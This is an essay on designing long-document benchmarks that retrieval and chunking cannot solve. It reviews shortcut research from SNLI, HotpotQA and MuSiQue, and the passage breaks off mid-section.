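# Designing Long-Document Benchmarks That Chunking and Retrieval Cannot Solve

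## What a long-document benchmark claims, and what counts as a shortcut

A long-document benchmark tests language models with questions about long texts, such as novels or companies' annual reports. The score is usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly. If a single paragraph is enough to answer most of the questions, the score mainly reflects how well the model finds the relevant paragraph, even though people tend to take a high score to mean that the model understands long texts.

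### Tokens, windows and chunks

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is roughly three-quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with in one request. The live context is the text in the window at a particular step, which may be far less than all the text available to the model.

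Context windows can now hold most books. OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so the whole novel would fit.

Suppose a ferry captain keeps a twelve-page logbook, with one page for each month of the year. Each page records the number of passengers, the breakdowns and any other notes the captain made. A page runs to about 300 words, or 400 tokens, so the whole logbook is about 4,800 tokens. No current model needs chunking or retrieval for a text this short, but the same issues come up with a log of five thousand pages.

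The simplest way to test a model on the log is full-input reading, where the model gets all twelve pages and the question in its window and answers. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) uses this as a baseline, with the whole document in one message and no tools. The paper's alternative is an agent (a model that works in steps and can use tools) that fetches the document one piece at a time. Each piece counts against the agent's token budget.

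A retrieval pipeline, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model only part of the text. It first cuts the document into chunks, short pieces of often a few hundred tokens; in the ferry log, each page can be one chunk. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline, with chunks of 512 tokens, in *LongBench v2*, a benchmark of 503 multiple-choice questions on long texts. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and does the same with the question and its answer options, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The pipeline ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question, keeps the top few, restores their original order and passes them to the language model. Bai and colleagues tried keeping from 4 to 256 chunks. Since 256 chunks come to 131,072 tokens, about the full window of the models they tested this way, at that setting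 the pipeline keeps every chunk of many documents.

Such a pipeline does well when asked how many passengers the ferry carried in May. The May page ranks near the top and contains all the evidence, meaning the part of the document from which the answer can be derived. This is a local question, one that can be answered from a single passage or a small fixed number of passages. Basic needle tests, which hide a fact in long unrelated text and ask for it, contain only local questions.

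Another question is in how many months the ferry carried more passengers than in the month before. All twelve pages mention passengers, so none stands out, and a pipeline that keeps four pages discards eight that the answer depends on. This is a whole-document question, meaning that its answer depends on information from most of the document or on comparisons across it.

### Needing the whole text, and needing it all at once

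Benchmark papers often merge two claims: that a question needs information from the whole document (the whole-text claim), and that the whole document must be in the context window at once (the all-at-once claim). The month-by-month question supports only the whole-text claim, because someone can answer it correctly by reading the log one page at a time and keeping track of two numbers, last month's passengers and the count of increases so far.

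Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, have an even plainer case. They imagine asking how many syllables there are in the Wikipedia article on New York City. Every word of the article bears on the answer, and anyone can count them line by line. (Their own purpose with the example is to separate scope, how much of the text the evidence takes up, from dispersion, which in their usage means how hard the evidence is to find.)

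A benchmark can make the whole-text claim without making the other. *SCROLLS* (2022), an early suite of long-text tasks, prioritizes datasets whose answers draw on several parts of the text, but its leaderboard is open to retrieval-based methods.

Belcak and colleagues challenge the all-at-once claim most directly. They stored long inputs as files, let models read the files selectively with ordinary command-line tools, and had the models condense their work into notes whenever the live context approached a limit of some tens of thousands of tokens. On seven long-input benchmarks, the models did about as well this way as with the full input in the window, and often better. Belcak and colleagues conclude that a large input does not by itself show that a task needs long context.

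I would put weight on that conclusion, but the experiment is weaker evidence about readers who really do have to get through everything.

The models seldom had to condense anything, and the amount of text passing through their windows stayed roughly constant as the documents grew. Belcak and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks need little information. Many of the questions therefore probably fail the whole-text claim too.

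Notes have limits, as an example from the same paper shows. An agent repeatedly uses a tool that tosses coins, and it has a fixed amount of room for notes. A running count of heads would fit easily, but the entire sequence would not, so an agent that needs the outcome of an arbitrary earlier toss must eventually fail. Belcak and colleagues reply that the full record can be saved outside the window, where the agent can look up the toss it needs. Similarly, a note-taker who hears the question only after finishing the ferry log can go back to the pages. The paper does not rule out tasks that benefit from a long live context. But a designer who wants to make the all-at-once claim has to show that notes and a second look both fail, which is much harder than showing that the evidence is spread out.

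Working past the window with notes is also ordinary practice by now. Anthropic advertises that its model Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its output using its own notes. The model's window in the company's chat product holds 500,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

The whole-text claim has stricter and looser versions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, label each of their 25 task types "Full" or "Partial". For instance, ordering events from the entire text is Full, while ordering the contents of one specified paragraph is Partial. But their definition of Full requires evidence from multiple distant spans, so three passages far apart would meet it. Finding out whether the ferry carried more people in May than in October takes two pages of the log, and would still take two if the log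 were five thousand pages long. By this report's earlier definition, that is a local question, however far apart the two pages are.

### When retrieval is a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tell a story about laboratory rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by seeing subtle differences in the colour of its walls. Rats have poor colour vision, and these rats turned out to be smelling the paint. This worked as a way through the maze, but it meant the researchers' conclusion about the rats' eyesight was wrong.

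A shortcut in a benchmark is a way of getting the answers right without the ability that the benchmark's designers say it measures. Geirhos and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard test data but fails when conditions change. They grant, though, that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which for a long-document benchmark means whoever interprets the score.

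Retrieval is a shortcut only when a benchmark score is taken as evidence of whole-document understanding. If a lawyer wants the termination clause of a 400-page contract, fetching that clause is the right thing to do, and a benchmark full of such questions is a fair test of retrieval. Goldman and colleagues, who call for harder benchmarks, say that retrieval tasks remain relevant and useful. But Bai and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of whether models "truly comprehend" long texts, so any question in it that retrieval can answer is a weakness.

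This is an issue of construct validity, a term borrowed from psychological testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test targets. They reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

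Like retrieval, memory can be a shortcut. A model may have seen a famous document in training, so it could answer a question about Miss Havisham without being given *Great Expectations*. Bai and colleagues tested for this by asking their questions without the documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still answered 33.1% of all the questions correctly and 40.0% of those about single documents, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since the wording of a question and its options can also help.

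*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026), a four-option test on long online discussions, shows more clearly how much that wording can help. The 18 models tested averaged 31.5% when given only the answer options, 38.0% when given the question but not the discussion, and 43.9% when given the full discussion. They could therefore get 13 of the 19 points above chance (25%) without the discussion, although Liu and colleagues are right to conclude that such cues are insufficient.

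A single passage that states the answer can also create a shortcut. Suppose the captain ends the December page by remarking that numbers rose in seven months out of eleven. The month-by-month question is now local, even though its wording hasn't changed, because one sentence answers it. Real documents contain many such sentences, in abstracts, executive summaries and closing chapters.

Chunk-by-chunk processing is harder to classify. The system asks the question of each chunk separately and merges the partial answers. To get the year's total of passengers, it takes one figure from each page and adds them up. All twelve pages contribute, so this is a shortcut only if the claim is that the system related the pages to one another, not if the claim is that it gathered information from the whole text. For example, the captain might decide in June that from July a return trip will count as one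 passenger instead of two. A figure of 300 on the September page would then mean something different from the same figure in April, and a system that processes September by itself could not detect the difference.

### How local questions inflate a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, of which 70 are local and 30 require the whole document. A system that answers 90% of the local questions correctly and guesses on the others would get 63 local questions right and, on average, 7.5 of the others. Its total of 70.5 would look like a decent command of long documents. If better retrieval then let it answer every local question correctly, its score would rise to 77.5, a gain large enough to publish, even though it would still be guessing on the whole-document questions.

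If *p* is the share of local questions, *a* the accuracy on them and *b* the accuracy on whole-document questions, the score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. With *p* at 0.7, a point of local accuracy adds 0.7 to the score, while a point of whole-document accuracy adds 0.3. This weighting can rank systems in the wrong order. A system that gets 80% of the local questions and 70% of the whole-document questions right scores 56 + 21 = 77, half a point below the system that guesses on any question that needs more than a few passages.

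Perfect local accuracy plus guessing averages 77.5, so a score well above that would be some evidence of whole-document ability. Luck makes this threshold slightly uncertain, because the number of correct guesses out of 30 has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and a pure guesser will occasionally get 12. The larger difficulty is that calculating the ceiling requires knowing which questions are local. Chen and colleagues label 11 of their 25 task types Partial, covering 660 of 1,500 samples, so anyone can score the two groups separately and try to estimate it. According to their comparison, LongBench v2 has no such labels. Even where labels exist, they are judgements about what a question needs, and one careless sentence on the December page is enough to make a label wrong.

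## Theory: which tasks can be solved from separate pieces

Whether a question is local depends on what its answer requires, and people can disagree about that. Goldman and colleagues offer two terms for settling such disagreements, scope and dispersion, which they use to compare tasks on inputs of the same length.

### Scope and dispersion

Goldman and colleagues define scope as the smallest amount of information needed to answer the question. They don't specify the unit, which could be tokens, sentences or table cells. They define dispersion as how hard that information is to find. Dispersion increases when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates its parts, and when the document states it in fewer places.

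They illustrate this with several questions about the New York City article. Asking for the city's population requires one easily found snippet, so scope and dispersion are both low. The syllable count mentioned earlier has large scope but low dispersion. Asking whether the mayor's election came before or after Hurricane Sandy requires two snippets from different parts of the article, which raises the dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage involves both large scope and high dispersion.

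Goldman and colleagues sorted the published benchmarks this way and found that most were demanding on one axis but few on both. Summarisation tasks were the main exception, though the book-length ones in their survey used texts of at most 20,000 tokens. The tasks with the largest scope, such as picking out the most common words in a long list, were artificial, and their evidence was easy to find.

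They say that the placements involve "a good deal of subjective judgements". For instance, in the main text they place common-word extraction, a task from a synthetic suite called RULER, among the tasks with the highest scope, but in the appendix they list RULER's aggregation tasks, which include it, under low scope. The broad finding can still hold despite this inconsistency, but the chart is unreliable for judging any single task.

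The two axes also leave out whether the pieces of evidence have to be compared. The syllable question has the largest possible scope, but a system that counts the syllables in each chunk and adds the totals will still get it right.

### A ladder of tasks

Ordering tasks by how much of the evidence a system must consider at once helps predict which systems will fail. The table orders questions about the ferry log this way, assuming the log is thousands of pages long.

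| What the task takes | Example | Retrieving a few chunks | Reading every chunk separately and merging the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | How many passengers were there in May? | Works | Works |
| A fixed number of passages | Were there more passengers in May than in October? | Works if the search finds each passage | Works if each chunk reports the relevant fact |
| One pass with a small running tally | In how many months did numbers rise? | Fails | Works with the right tally |
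| Comparing many pairs | Which entries contradict each other? | A single search fails | Misses pairs that fall in different chunks |
| Comparing triples | Which three entries cannot all be true? | A single search fails | Misses nearly all triples |

Retrieval struggles when a tally has to cover the whole log, as in the month-by-month question. It has a further problem with contradictions, because entries that contradict each other aren't usually labeled as contradictory, so the question contains nothing for the search to match.

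Reading chunk by chunk can work for a task that combines information from the whole document, but only if the model extracts the right information from each chunk. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, use the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3 and 5 and another contains 9 and 12. If the model extracts only the smallest number from each chunk, it is left with 3 and 9 and answers 9 instead of 5. In their system, a planning model rewrites the instruction to ask for the two smallest numbers from each chunk, which gives the correct answer.

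The question about monthly rises works similarly. However long the log is, each chunk needs to supply only three numbers: the passenger count for its first month, the count for its last month, and the number of rises within the chunk. The merging step adds up the rises, and adds one more whenever a chunk's first count is higher than the previous chunk's last count.

Xu and colleagues also give a formula for what chunking costs. They write the score of a chunked system, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product of three ratios:

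ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

The task ratio is the fraction of the ideal score that a perfect merging step could achieve with perfect reports from every chunk. If it is 0.4, the system can never score above 40% of the ideal, however good its models are. Xu and colleagues call this the "Silo Effect". The other two ratios account for mistakes in merging and within chunks.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks at 128,000 tokens, with five models from 2024 and chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The models looked up the value for a key about equally well at every chunk size. They were mostly better at finding numbers, answering questions and summarising when the text was split into chunks, because they lost accuracy on long inputs. They did badly with chunks when guessing the name of a masked speaker in a dialogue script, which Xu and colleagues attribute to clues that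 only make sense together.

This is suggestive, but they could only infer the task ratio from how scores changed with chunk size. When chunking beats full-input reading, a benchmark designer also can't tell from the result alone whether the questions are easy to split up or the model is just bad at reading long inputs. And the task ratio depends on how much information can be passed on from each chunk, since nothing is lost if that includes the chunk's full text.

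### Counting comparisons

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, quantify a ladder of this kind with a measure they call corpus task complexity (CTC). For a corpus of *N* documents, each of which can be as short as a sentence, they imagine an oracle that answers any question about a small piece of text, such as whether a document is relevant or whether two claims contradict each other. The piece must stay small as the corpus grows. A task's CTC is how fast the minimum number of oracle calls needed to solve it grows with *N*.

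To find out when Ralph Lauren was founded, a procedure can query the oracle about each document in turn, which takes 100 calls for 100 documents. It can't safely skip any, since the date might be in the last one. To find all contradictions, it queries the oracle about each pair of documents, which takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 calls for *N* documents, or 4,950 for 100. With 200 documents, the lookup takes 200 calls and finding the contradictions takes 19,900. The number of calls therefore grows in proportion to *N* for the lookup and roughly with *N* squared for the contradictions.

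Questions that require two documents are still linear. Answering "What company did Rex Maughan acquire?" takes a passage about Maughan and another about Forever Living Products, the company he founded, but one pass for each is enough. Counting is linear too, as in the Oolong benchmark, where the model must classify items and report totals.

Sorting documents into topics falls in between. To find the passages on the rarest topic, a procedure can compare each new passage with one example of every topic found so far, which takes about *N* × *M* calls for *N* passages and *M* topics. With three topics, the number of calls grows linearly with *N*. In one version of the task, *M* is about a fifth of *N*, so the number of calls grows with *N* squared again.

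We can use these counts to calculate what chunking misses. Suppose a system splits a document with 100 claims into ten chunks of ten claims each. Each chunk holds 45 pairs, so only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9%, share a chunk. If contradictions fall at random, the system will miss about 91% of them, however carefully it reads each chunk. In general, the share of pairs that share a chunk is (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *c* is the number of claims in a chunk and *N* is the number in the document. With 1,000 claims and the same chunk size, it falls below 1%.

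Chunking splits up a larger share of triples than of pairs. Suppose that, according to three log entries, the ferry made three trips one day, never carries more than 40 people at once, and carried 150 people that day. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. A hundred claims make 161,700 triples, and only 1,200 of them, about 0.7%, have all three claims in the same one of the ten chunks.

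### What notes can carry

The 9% figure assumes that the system reports only the contradictions found within each chunk. A better system would copy every claim into one list. If each of the 100 claims sits on its own 400-token page, the document is 40,000 tokens long, but a list of the claims at 25 tokens each is only 2,500. A model can read that list in one pass, with all 4,950 pairs available to compare, so chunking loses nothing even though the task is quadratic.

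So a designer who wants to defeat chunking has to consider how much the notes must contain. The monthly rises needed three numbers per chunk, and simple claims need a sentence each. But suppose the April page mentions in passing that the mate was ashore with a broken leg, and a September entry describes him diving to free the propeller in April. A note-taker reading the April page has no reason to record the broken leg, so the notes would have to keep almost everything to catch the contradiction reliably. Xu and colleagues similarly say that chunking fails on the masked speaker task unless the merging step gets back nearly the entire input.

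A system can also reread the text in different combinations instead of keeping notes. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2012) works out the minimum amount of rereading for jobs split across many computers, measured as the average number of pieces of work that each input has to go into. For counting words, that number is one, however small the pieces are.

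Covering every pair takes many more windows. If there are 100 claims and a window holds ten, each claim shares a window with only nine of the 99 others at a time, so it must appear in at least 11 windows. That makes at least 110 windows in all, compared with ten for a single pass. A simple scheme covers every pair by dividing the claims into 20 groups of five and putting every two groups together in a window, which takes 190 windows. *Assignment of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (2015) addresses the same requirement for inputs of different lengths, which real documents have.

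Database researchers already use this with language models. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) describes a prompt that contains two blocks of entries and asks for every matching pair between them. In *SEMA-SQL* (2026), comparing 7 entries with 32 others one pair at a time takes 224 model calls, while batching takes four, plus one to choose the batch size. Even with larger batches, doubling the corpus still roughly quadruples the number of windows if the window size stays fixed.

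Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a system that works along these lines. It stores the document outside the window, and the model writes code that examines parts of it and calls further models on them. One of their tests, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 queries over inputs of 32,000 tokens. A typical query is to list every pair of users who have both posted at least one question about a number or a place. The F1 score, here from 0 to 100, penalises both missing and wrong pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 with the full input in its window. The system, also using GPT-5, scored 58 with one level of further calls and 76 with three.

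Zhang and colleagues describe this task as quadratic. They made the model list the pairs because a system can answer many questions about pairs by counting the qualifying users and calculating the number of pairs. Even when it must list them, a system needs to classify each question only once. It can then mark which users qualify and have ordinary code write out the pairs, so the amount of reading grows linearly even though the output grows quadratically. The result is good evidence that a system can produce the pairs from stored labels and code, but weak evidence that a task about pairs forces a model to compare passages.

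An agent that summarised its context whenever the window filled up also scored 0.1. It probably never summarised anything, because 32,000 tokens fit easily into GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so its score is weak evidence about notes.

### The CTC-Bench experiments

Singhal and colleagues also built a benchmark, CTC-Bench, to test whether models do worse on the tasks they class as more complex. Of its 22 tasks, 12 are linear and 10 grow faster than linearly. The faster-growing tasks include finding contradictions, matching questions to the documents that answer them, and putting shuffled passages back in order.

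The contradiction task uses sentences from medical abstracts. A language model wrote a contradicting counterpart to three of them, and the model under test has to find the three pairs. A typical input has 56 claims at 2,000 tokens and 762 at 32,000, so the number of possible pairs grows from 1,540 to about 290,000. In a linear version of the task, one half of a contradictory pair becomes the question, and the model only has to find the other half. The linear version is a good control because the medical text is equally difficult in both versions.

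They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, separately on each task, usually with 20,000 examples at the same lengths as the test, so poor scores are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the task. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on linear tasks and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the others. Scores fell by less than 0.1 on ten of the 12 linear tasks and by more than 0.1 on seven of the other ten.

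The averages are rough because they mix different kinds of score. Comparing four linear tasks with their pairwise versions is more convincing. The gap between the two versions grew with length in all four tasks, and grew faster where the underlying judgement was harder.

That comparison used block-sparse attention, the part of the study closest to chunking. Attention is how a model relates each token to others in its window. Full attention lets a token in one document use information from any earlier document, but with block-sparse attention the model encodes each document separately, and only the question and answer tokens can use information from all of them.

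This made almost no difference on the linear tasks, but on the others it reduced the full-attention score by 26.9% at 2,000 tokens and 65.9% at 32,000. The separation was incomplete because Singhal and colleagues left unchanged the three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers that don't use ordinary attention. But they found the same pattern in Llama and OLMo models on one linear task and the contradiction task.

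This supports the idea that models do worse on some tasks when they process documents separately. The experiments didn't include retrieval or chunking pipelines, a frontier model, or an agent that can run code, so they don't show whether these would fail on such tasks. Singhal and colleagues argue that agents are impractical for such tasks on large corpora, because an agent that spells out every comparison would have to generate an amount of text proportional to *N* squared. Code that calls a model in a loop, as in Zhang and colleagues' system, avoids writing out each comparison but still has to make every call.

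### How firm the classes are

The definition of CTC refers to the best possible procedure, but Singhal and colleagues classify tasks by the best procedure they could think of, because it is hard to prove that no better one exists. A task they classify as quadratic could therefore be reclassified if someone finds a faster procedure.

Several of Singhal and colleagues' tasks can be solved in fewer steps than they count. In X-Absence, the model gets two shuffled collections of passages and has to find the few that appear in only one of them. Singhal and colleagues count a comparison for every pair of passages. But the matching passages are exact copies, so a short program can find them by computing a hash of each passage, a code that is the same for identical texts. The program stores the codes from one collection and looks up those from the other, which takes one step per passage and no language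 model. This method would not work if the copies were paraphrased, which Singhal and colleagues suggest as a harder variant.

In Textgroups, the paper's example of a cubic task, the goal is to find three passages whose noun counts add up to a target. An oracle that counts nouns needs only one call per passage, and the rest is arithmetic. The paper allows some arithmetic that takes little compute outside the oracle when it classes counting tasks as linear, so not allowing it here seems inconsistent.

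Matching questions to documents is quadratic if the oracle has to check every combination. But a retrieval pipeline can run a search for each question and check only the top few results. The same method may work for finding contradictions. In one of the pairs, one claim is that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer, and the other is that it increases the risk. Searching with either claim would probably rank the other near the top. With five candidates per claim, a system would check at most 500 pairs out of 4,950. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the corpus could reduce the count. A designer therefore can't rely on the quadratic label and should try a search from every passage before concluding that retrieval fails.

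Proofs of this kind exist for some tasks. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) represent each document as a list of zeros and ones that records which key words it contains. They prove that any algorithm needs close to *N* squared time to find the most similar or least similar pair among *N* documents, even if it uses hashing or indexing. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that, roughly, no method for solving certain logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. It also covers only the worst case, and a real collection of documents may be much easier.

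Even a proof like this would not support the all-at-once claim, because it limits computing time, not window size. A program could keep all the lists in a file and compare them two at a time.

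## Shortcuts found in short-text benchmarks

Whether a question needs several pieces of text depends partly on incidental details, such as its wording and what else is on the page. Complexity classes don't cover these details, so designers have to look for them in the data. Language researchers learned this from short texts, mostly between 2018 and 2021. Their main tool was the partial-input test, which withholds part of the input, such as the passage or the question, and measures how much the score drops.

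### Labelling a sentence without its context

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of more than 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks. Crowd workers repeatedly wrote entailed hypotheses by making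 the caption vaguer, neutral ones by adding a purpose, and contradictions by adding "not".

A model can learn shortcuts instead of the task. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without their captions. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label. Some of the cues were accidental. For example, the word "cat" was associated with the contradiction label, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

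Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but human writing habits can't be the whole explanation. On one dataset that a program generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%).

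### Reading without the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested whether models need both the question and the passage to do well on reading comprehension datasets. They retrained models on data with either the questions or the passages scrambled. One of the datasets, the Children's Book Test, gives a model 20 sentences of a story and asks for the word missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. On bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks, models given only the passage got more than half the answers right on 14 tasks.

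SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, looked much better. Its F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. The 4.0 is weaker evidence than it seems, because SQuAD answers have to be copied from the passage. Kaushik and Lipton therefore hid the answers among random words, and a model that guessed correctly would still have had to find the answer there.

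The experiment closest to long documents kept only the last of the 20 story sentences. Accuracy on missing names was 22.8%, compared with 22.6% for the whole passage. With only the last sentence, accuracy rose for prepositions and fell for verbs and common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton rightly recommend that researchers always check how much of the context a model needs. But another model in the same paper got 74.9% of the names right from the full passage, so the other 19 sentences may have contained plenty of information that this weaker model couldn't use.

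### Multi-hop questions with an unnecessary hop

A multi-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to find another. These questions are the closest precedent for whole-document questions, because they are meant to require more than one passage.

HotpotQA, released in 2018, has about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. In the standard version, each question comes with ten paragraphs. The question writer worked from two of them, and the other eight are distractors that a search picked because they share words with the question.

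Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, work through a question about a nature reserve in Congo, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the reserve protects. The intended route has two hops:

1. The paragraph on the reserve names the animal as the bonobo.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

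The eight distractors describe other nature reserves, some islands and a French commune with rich fossil beds. One mentions a few goats on an island, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and that paragraph gives a former name. A reader can therefore find the answer without reading about the reserve.

To find out how common this was, Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, to read each paragraph separately with the question. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

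Graduate students also did nearly as well without one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary. On 200 questions like the bonobo one, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues removed that paragraph.

They then sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 were like the bonobo question, with distractors too weak to compete with the answer. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One is about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, described as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder, so the description is unnecessary. Eight more were ordinary one-sentence lookups, and the remaining four had faulty answers.

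Better distractors can only help with the 35 questions whose distractors were weak. When Min and colleagues added paragraphs chosen to fool their model, its score fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on distractors of the same kind. A designer who tested the new distractors only against the old model would have wrongly concluded that they solved the problem.

They also tried a much larger pool, which is closer to a long document. With 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, the model scored 39.1, and adding the two intended paragraphs raised this to 53.1. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the search failing to find the evidence. For example, the bonobo question never mentions bonobos, so a search for its words misses the paragraph with the answer. A single search over a large collection can fail on a question that has a shortcut in a set of ten paragraphs, so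 a designer has to test each question in the text where it will appear.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used a model that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. Finding the sentence is easier than answering the question, but the method often works because the sentence shares words with the question. For example, one question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route is to identify the company, the Oberoi Group, first. But one sentence describes a hotel company "with its head office in Delhi", and the shared words are enough to find it.

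Chen and Durrett also tested WikiHop, a multiple-choice, multi-hop dataset. A model given the question and the options but no documents scored 59.7%, while the best full system they compared it with scored 64.8%.

### Disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph model shows how well a system can do without combining facts, but not how a more capable system got its score. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the latter. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, their term for reaching an answer without connecting the facts that support it.

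Their example question is which country became independent when the cold war started. One fact dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The test runs the model twice, once without the cold war fact and once without the independence fact, and keeps the more confident of the two answers. If that answer is India, the model didn't need to see the two facts together, and may have just found the only country in the text with an independence date.

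For questions with more than two supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and runs the model without each group in turn. With *n* facts there are 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 divisions, so three facts give three divisions and four give seven. If the model succeeds on any division, the question counts as solved by disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. According to the test, it could have earned all but 17.5 of those points without connecting the facts. An older, much simpler neural network had roughly the same number of points that it could not have earned this way, so most of the apparent progress between the two models was in disconnected reasoning.

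I treat the 17.5 as a low estimate of how much XLNet connected facts, because the test assumes that any shortcut a model can use with a fact missing, it also uses when the fact is there. When Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, it correctly attributed nearly the whole score to disconnected reasoning. This shows that the test detects models that can't connect facts, but not that it gives full credit to models that do. They also acknowledge that the test penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact, which is a much bigger problem with today's models.

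The remedy was to require the model to detect missing information. Each question now comes with three versions of the text, one with both supporting facts and two with one of them removed. The model gets credit for its answer only if it also correctly classifies all three versions as sufficient or insufficient. An XLNet model trained specifically to exploit disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new version.

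### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

The same researchers then built a dataset with this problem in mind. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) begins with a calculation that shows why longer chains don't help by themselves. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. At 80% per step, that is 64% for two steps and 41% for four. If the model can also answer the last step without the earlier ones half the time, skipping them lowers its accuracy on two-step questions from 64% to 50% but raises it on four-step questions from 41% to 50%. The shortcut therefore has to work less often as the chain gets longer, or the benchmark rewards it.

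HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote multi-step questions from scratch, whereas Trivedi and colleagues built them by joining single-step questions from five existing datasets. Two questions can be joined when the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. The combined question is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

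Before joining a pair of questions, they checked that the later one depended on the earlier one. They removed the name from the later question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the pair was usually dropped. 26.5% of the later questions passed this check. They also dropped about a quarter of the opening questions because the models could answer them without any paragraph.

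They linked the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps, and crowd workers rewrote each as a natural question. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them answer other questions in the collection, so they look as much like evidence as the supporting paragraphs do.

A single-paragraph model scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The DiRe score, which measures how well a trained model can do with disconnected reasoning, fell from 68.8 on HotpotQA to 37.8 on MuSiQue. The drop is large, but MuSiQue is also harder overall. The best full model scored 49.8 on it, and the single-paragraph model still reached almost two-thirds of that score. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the name-removal check on the finished validation questions, 21% of the later steps failed.

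They also tested what each part of the method contributed:

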